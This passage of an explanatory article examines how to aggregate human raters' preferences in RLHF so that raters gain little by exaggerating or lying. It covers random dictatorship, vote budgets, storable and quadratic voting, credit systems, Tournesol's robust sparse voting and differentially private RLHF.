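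With one vote each, Raters 1 and 2 tie, so a proportional rule gives the balanced answer half the time and the terse answer half the time. If Rater 1 claims to dislike warmth, the result stays the same, because Rater 1 still has only one vote for the terse answer. The average total reward is 0.875, compared with 1 under a developer who adds up the rewards of honest raters, and 0.75 if Rater 1 lies to that developer.

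The argument requires that people's preferences about different questions don't interact. For example, a rater may not mind whether a chatbot writes jokes about politicians, as long as it treats both parties alike, so their best vote on one party depends on the result for the other. Real chatbots can also answer a question in countless ways. If the developer let raters choose between three or more complete answers, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem could apply again.

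### Random dictatorship on real preferences

The proportional rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the system draws one person for each question and does what that person would choose. A person's report matters only if the system draws them, so they have reason to report honestly. The probability of being drawn can differ between people but must not depend on what they report. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that ordinary RLHF already sets such probabilities implicitly, through who gets to rate and how much they rate.

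Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model, which chooses its answers at random with suitable probabilities, can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore doesn't need to run the lottery or train a model for each person.

A random dictatorship can do badly when a few people care a lot. Suppose nine raters each prefer the terse answer by 0.1 and a tenth prefers the balanced answer by 1. The balanced answer has the higher total reward, but a random dictatorship picks the terse one 90% of the time. Always giving the balanced answer would raise the total reward by 0.05 compared with a coin toss, while the random dictatorship lowers it by 0.04. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed probabilities, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible gain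 over a coin toss.

This is consistent with the guarantee of at least 1/k because the two results measure welfare from different baselines. If each rater's less preferred answer counts as zero instead, the same lottery gives a welfare of 0.91 out of a possible 1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss using preferences fitted to four sets of real choices. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose where to send donated food. The third was Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, and the fourth was Community Alignment, which contains 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. The table shows how much welfare is lost by using a random dictatorship instead of the model that maximises total welfare, with a coin toss as the zero point. The majority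 margin is the average gap between the shares of people who prefer each answer, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20. The last column shows how often the fitted preferences predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

| Choices | Welfare loss | Majority margin | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
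| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is greater where people disagree more. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, because preferences that predict only 60% of choices are mostly noise, and noise makes people appear to disagree more than they do.

Part of the loss comes from sometimes following the minority, not from ignoring how much people care. On a question that splits people 80 to 20, a random dictatorship follows the minority a fifth of the time, which would lose 40% of the gain from majority rule even if everyone cared equally. Taking a majority vote on each question is also strategyproof and avoids this loss, but the published comparison doesn't include it. The comparison also assumes that everyone reports honestly under every rule, so it shows how much a strategyproof rule loses but not how much loss it would prevent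 if raters were trying to influence the model.

On the chatbot data, the random dictatorship also left some people worse off than a coin toss would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the model that maximises total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the best model that keeps everyone's welfare above a chosen minimum, though this lowers average welfare somewhat. They do not claim that this method is strategyproof.

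### When raters can change only the direction of a choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same mathematics to prove that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, they can lie only about which answer that is, and the trained model has the same effect as a random dictatorship.

In the usual model of RLHF, however, raters' choices vary, and the developer takes consistent choices as a sign of a strong preference. A rater can therefore exaggerate a mild preference by choosing the same answer every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a rater always benefits from claiming a stronger preference, however strong the claim already is.

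The gain is limited because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. The table shows how far a rater who makes a tenth of the choices can move an answer's probability away from one half.

| Rater's lead for the answer, in points | How often they honestly choose it | Shift if honest | Shift if they always choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.040 | 0.050 |
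| 4.6 | 99% | 0.049 | 0.050 |

People with weak preferences have the most to gain from exaggerating, while people with strong preferences have almost nothing to gain. It is also debatable whether exaggerating is dishonest, because a rater who slightly prefers terse answers and always clicks on them has followed the instruction to choose the better answer.

This appears to conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, but the methods in their examples estimate each rater's weights separately and then add or compare the rewards. A rater can make their weights look very large, or pretend to dislike warmth, and the method applies those false weights to other answers. When a developer pools the choices instead, and the model faces the same questions in use as in training, each choice has a limited effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues also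 assume that raters waver, and Wojtowicz and colleagues agree that raters can manipulate RLHF in that case.

The 1/k bound also still holds. Pooled RLHF is strategyproof only if it becomes a random dictatorship, which can achieve as little as 1/k of the best total reward.

### The cost of ignoring strength

Medians, majority votes and random dictatorships prevent exaggeration by giving no extra influence to people who say they care more. This means that people who really do care more, such as the students who need information about grants, get no extra influence either. The developer can't fix this by giving more weight to raters who report strong feelings, because everyone would then have a reason to exaggerate.

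Strength of preference is hard to observe in other ways. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, in *ResponseRank*, note that someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. They try to infer strength from signals such as how quickly people answer and how much raters agree, but warn that these signals are often noisy and reflect factors other than strength. Response times might work for raters who don't care about the result, but a rater who wanted to influence the model and knew that quick answers counted for more could answer quickly.

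A strategyproof vote works well when raters have similar stakes in the outcome, as they may when judging tone, because the majority's choice is then usually close to the best one. But if a decision slightly benefits most people and badly hurts a few, the majority will reliably choose the wrong answer, even when everyone votes honestly.

A strategyproof rule can still reveal some information about how strongly people care. It can't reward a person for claiming to care more than others do, because no report can enlarge that person's menu, but the menu can contain trade-offs between questions. Suppose each rater has one extra vote to place on either of two questions, and every vote shifts the probability of an answer by the same fixed amount. Raters then do best to place the extra vote on the question they care about more, so the developer learns which question that is.

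## Vote budgets and limits on influence in repeated rating

A rater who judges many comparisons can show which ones matter most to them, as long as they can emphasize only a limited number. Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons and can mark some as important. Each judgement raises the chance of the rater's preferred answer by one percentage point, and a mark adds another point. The rater cares strongly about 30 comparisons, where getting the preferred answer is worth 3, and mildly about the other 70, where it is worth 1.

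| Marks allowed | Strong comparisons marked | Mild comparisons marked | Gain from the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, honest | 30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| No limit, exaggerating | 30 | 70 | 1.60 |
| 30, honest | 30 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 30, ten misplaced | 20 | 10 | 0.70 |

Without a limit on marks, every rater does best to mark every comparison, so the developer learns nothing from the marks. If each rater has only 30 marks, a rater who uses one to exaggerate a mild preference can't use it to emphasize a strong one.

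This assumes that a mark has the same effect on every comparison. If raters know that their side will easily win one of the 30 strong comparisons, they do better to use that mark on a close one they care less about. The marks also show only how much each rater cares about one comparison relative to another, since a rater who cares intensely about everything gets the same 30 marks as one who hardly cares at all.

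Equal budgets can still protect a majority. In the example based on Kleine Buening and colleagues' work, the rater who claimed to love emoji would have lost by about ten to one if every rater's values had to add up to 1.

### Linking decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that such budgets can work for almost any group decision that recurs often enough. They begin with two people choosing between two options. Each person prefers one option by either 1 or 2, and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. If the two disagree, an ordinary vote ties and a coin toss settles it. In one out of eight decisions overall, the toss favours the person who cares less. Asking how much they care doesn't help, because both would say 2. But if there are two such decisions, the organiser can ask each person which one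 they care about more.

When there are many decisions, the organiser gives each person a quota for every possible preference. In the example, each person must report a strong preference for the first option in a quarter of the decisions, a mild one in another quarter, and so on. The organiser then treats the reports as true and chooses the best option for each decision.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

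- The organiser knows how often each person holds each possible preference.
- Preferences are independent between people and from one decision to the next.
- A person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate decisions, and doesn't depend on what others know.
- The organiser's target rule is efficient, meaning that no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility without giving someone else a lower one.

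Under these assumptions, there is an equilibrium in which people lie only when their quotas force them to. As the number of decisions grows, the chance that any given decision differs from the target shrinks to zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein also proved that anyone who reports as honestly as the quotas allow gets close to their target utility whatever the others do, and that the most a member of a colluding group can gain per decision shrinks to zero. With three or more people, this requires the organiser to check a group's reports for suspicious patterns and replace those reports with random ones.

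*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the 2007 paper's definition of "approximately truthful" by loosening a bound. The theorem holds with the looser bound, and the fraction of lies still vanishes.

The share of reports that the budget forces to be false falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. If a rater cares strongly about each comparison with probability 0.3, the number of strong ones in 100 will typically differ from 30 by about four, so about four marks will be missing or misplaced. In 10,000 comparisons, about 37 marks will be, or 0.4% of the total number of comparisons.

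Raters are unlikely to fit these assumptions exactly. A nurse may care strongly about every medical question, but a 30% quota would force the nurse to call 70 out of 100 medical prompts unimportant. Preferences can also change over time. If a rater comes to care strongly about half the comparisons while the quota stays at 30%, the rater will have to call about 20 in every 100 unimportant despite caring strongly about them, and a longer run won't help. The developer could re-estimate the quota from recent reports, but raters would then have a reason to overstate how often they care strongly.

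### Storable votes

In 2005, the economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler budget, called storable votes, for committees that make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Members can save votes on matters they care little about and cast several on a later one. Her motivating example was the council of the European Central Bank, which met every month to decide whether to change interest rates. Unlike quotas, storable votes don't require the organiser to know how often people care.

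Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested a version of storable votes with 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each group voted on two or three proposals in turn. Students had one vote per proposal, plus two or three bonus votes to use when they liked. For each proposal, a computer told each student which side they were on and how many points, from 1 to 100, they would earn if that side won. They did not know in advance what later proposals would be worth to them.

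The researchers compared the students' earnings with what one vote per proposal would have produced, counting only earnings above those from random decisions. Storable votes raised this surplus by 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, but lowered it by 3% in groups of three. Groups of two gain the most because ordinary voting settles all their disagreements at random. Groups of three always have a majority, and stored votes can overturn it even when the minority cares little about the proposal. For example, a student who has saved three votes for the last proposal can use them to defeat two opponents who have one each, even if the outcome hardly matters to that student.

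The theory had predicted this pattern, including the loss. Few students used the theory's exact thresholds, but nearly all tended to cast more votes when more was at stake, which was enough to capture 93% of the available gain on average. The students could not vote against their own side, so the experiment tested how people spread their votes but not whether they would misstate which option they preferred.

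Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, compared these two kinds of vote budget in an experiment on four California ballot propositions. Under quadratic voting, casting x votes on a question uses x² credits, so each additional vote uses more credits than the last. In 10,000 simulated elections for each system, based on the participants' responses, both systems gave higher average welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting did better on average, but it more often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake.

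*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) studies how voters with fixed budgets might collude. For example, two people might have 100 credits each and care about different questions. Alone, each can buy ten votes on their own question. If both agree to spend 50 credits on each question, together they cast about 14 votes on each, because each additional vote a person buys on a question costs more than the last. Storable votes don't give colluders these extra votes, since every vote costs the same.

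### Credits for repeated allocation

Budgets can also limit bids made in an artificial currency. In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) consider laboratories that share a computer cluster, which only one can use at a time. Each laboratory receives credits in proportion to its fair share and can use them only to bid for time slots. The highest bidder for each slot gets it and spends the credits it bid.

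A laboratory with a 10% share would ideally get the tenth of the slots that it values most. Lin and colleagues proved that, over a long run, it can secure about 59% of the value of those slots, however the other laboratories bid. It does this by bidding only for slots in its top tenth and choosing each bid at random, so that rivals can't predict its bid and go slightly higher. No mechanism can guarantee every participant more than about 63%. The organiser doesn't need to know how the laboratories value the slots, but each laboratory's values must be independent over time.

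*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) replaces the auction with a lottery. Buyers spread their credits over several items, and a buyer's chance of getting an item rises with their share of the credits placed on it. Most such schemes give out credits once, which suits a fixed number of rounds. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) describes "karma" systems for allocations that continue indefinitely, which keep the total supply of credits constant, for example by redistributing the credits spent in each round. A developer who collects ratings every week would need a similar system.

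Unlike time on a computer cluster, a chatbot's behavior is shared by all its users, so if two raters want a warmer chatbot, each would like the other to spend the credits. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this free-riding for resources such as telescope data, which many researchers can use at once. Its solution requires excluding people who don't contribute enough, for instance by giving them the data later. A developer could exclude raters only by offering different versions of the chatbot, but the original problem is disagreement about a single shared version.

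### How far one rater or a group can move a score

A developer can also limit the damage from lies without making honesty the best strategy. On a scale from 0 to 1, one rater in 1,000 can move a plain average by at most 0.001, and a coordinated group of 50 can move it by at most 0.05. Raters reach these limits only by switching from one end of the scale to the other. If the 50 raters' honest rating is 0.8, reporting 1 instead adds only 0.01 to the average.

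The median has no such fixed limit, because its movement depends on the other reports. The table shows how far it moves when one rater, or a group of 50, switches from 0 to 1.

| Reports of the other raters | One rater in 1,000 | Fifty raters in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| Spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| Split almost equally between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

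The median is much more stable than the average when people broadly agree, but much less stable when they are split into two camps. It is strategyproof even then, so the last row matters mainly because of accounts that shouldn't be voting, since fifty fake ones could decide the result.

Both rules also fail when few people rate an item. If only three of the 1,000 raters score an answer, each controls a third of the average. If only one does, that rater sets the score under either rule.

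### Tournesol and robust sparse voting

Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Most videos have few ratings, so the platform needs protection against people who target those videos. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule under which removing all of one voter's ratings changes any item's score by at most a chosen number L. F voters can therefore shift a score by at most F × L, however few others have rated the item.

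The basic step is a median with a pull towards zero. The system chooses the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances between z and the reports.

Each report pulls the score towards itself with a force of 1, and the first term pulls it back towards zero with a force of z/L. With L = 0.1, one report of 1 gives a score of 0.1, three give 0.3, and ten or more give 1. If 20 honest raters report 1 and five attackers report −5, the score is still 1. But the first term also limits small groups of honest raters, so three who agree on 1 get a score of only 0.3.

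For one item on a fixed scale, this step is equivalent to taking the median of the reports and a set of fixed numbers, as in Moulin's rules, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The full algorithm, Mehestan, also rescales each person's scores by comparing them with other people's, to correct for harsh and generous raters. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether the full system is strategyproof.

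They also proved that Mehestan recovers the true scores when everyone agrees and enough people rate each item. The theorem can require many raters, for example more than 1,280 per item when L = 0.1 and the true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious. The malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, so the simulations did not include attackers who adapt to the rule.

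A limit on each account's influence does little if one person can open many accounts. According to *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), Tournesol addresses this by trusting users with an email address from an organisation that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. Trusted users can vouch for others, but one user's vouches can raise the total trust of all accounts by at most four times that user's own trust.

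Untrusted accounts can still vote, but on each video their combined extra voting power is at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' total, where a fully trusted user counts as 1. If 20 fully trusted users have rated a video publicly, a thousand fake accounts together count as four fully trusted users. If no trusted user has rated it, the fake accounts count as two and, with Tournesol's L of 0.1, can move the score by at most 0.2, or about 20 points on the site's scale from −100 to 100.

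These protections don't stop a coordinated group of real people. Fifty trusted members could move a video's score by up to 5, which is outside the normal range, unless enough other users had also rated the video.

Tournesol has used the system since September 2023, and Hoang and colleagues report over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. They tested it against dishonest users only in simulations, where looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

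### Random selection and secret rules

Selecting raters at random makes it harder for an organised group to dominate the feedback. Consider a chatbot with 10,000 users, of whom 500 belong to such a group. If all 500 submit feedback but only 5% of the other users do, the group supplies 51% of the feedback. If 100 users are instead invited at random and all of them take part, the panel would contain five members of the group on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time.

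A panel member still has a reason to exaggerate if the developer averages the reports, and has more influence than in a large crowd. Drawing a panel therefore isn't the same as a random dictatorship.

The developer should assign the comparisons at random too, so that nobody can tilt the result by choosing prompts. Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof requires each rater's share of the labels to be the same for every kind of question, and random assignment also helps to meet this condition.

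Random selection suits some questions better than others. Coyne argues that when raters supply evidence, developers should choose them for what they know. Coyne also objects to judging raters by their agreement with each other when the aim is to learn a population's preferences. A developer who removed dissenting raters to catch a coordinated group could also remove an honest minority.

Keeping the aggregation rule secret reduces the gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it. If Ana reports 0 instead of 0.2 while Ben and Cleo are honest, she gains under an average but not under a median. If she thinks the two rules are equally likely, her expected gain is half what it would be if she knew the developer used an average. She would lose only if the rule were a median and someone else wanted less than 0.2.

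In repeated rating, people can also vary their reports and see how the result changes. Allouah and colleagues point out that social media companies keep their algorithms secret, yet an industry of fake accounts still manipulates them. Secrecy also prevents honest raters from checking how the developer uses their ratings. Tournesol encourages openness instead. It lets users keep a rating private but counts it half as much as a public one, because outsiders cannot audit it.

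### Trials on RLHF data

No published trial appears to have tested linked decisions, storable votes or artificial currencies on RLHF data. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what a random dictatorship would produce from people's choices between chatbot answers, but those people did not choose under that rule.

The closest thing to a tested limit on influence comes from privacy research. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to prevent anyone from working out a rater's preferences from the trained reward model. The method limits how much the model can depend on all of one rater's labels together. Changing all of them can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

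Flipping some of the labels at random is a simpler way to meet this standard, but it destroys most of the information when each rater supplies many labels. With ε = 1 and 100 labels per rater, the system would keep the true label only 50.25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead average each rater's effect on a training step, remove outliers and add noise. In tests on summarisation and on generating text with a given sentiment, their method outperformed others with the same kind of privacy guarantee.

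The same guarantee limits what a rater can gain by lying. Leaving δ aside, with ε = 0.1 one rater could raise the probability of a result from 20% to at most about 22%. With ε = 1 the limit is 54%, which is too high to do much to discourage lying. The limits multiply across raters, so with ε = 0.1, 50 raters acting together could in principle make a result 148 times as likely, and the guarantee offers no real protection against them.
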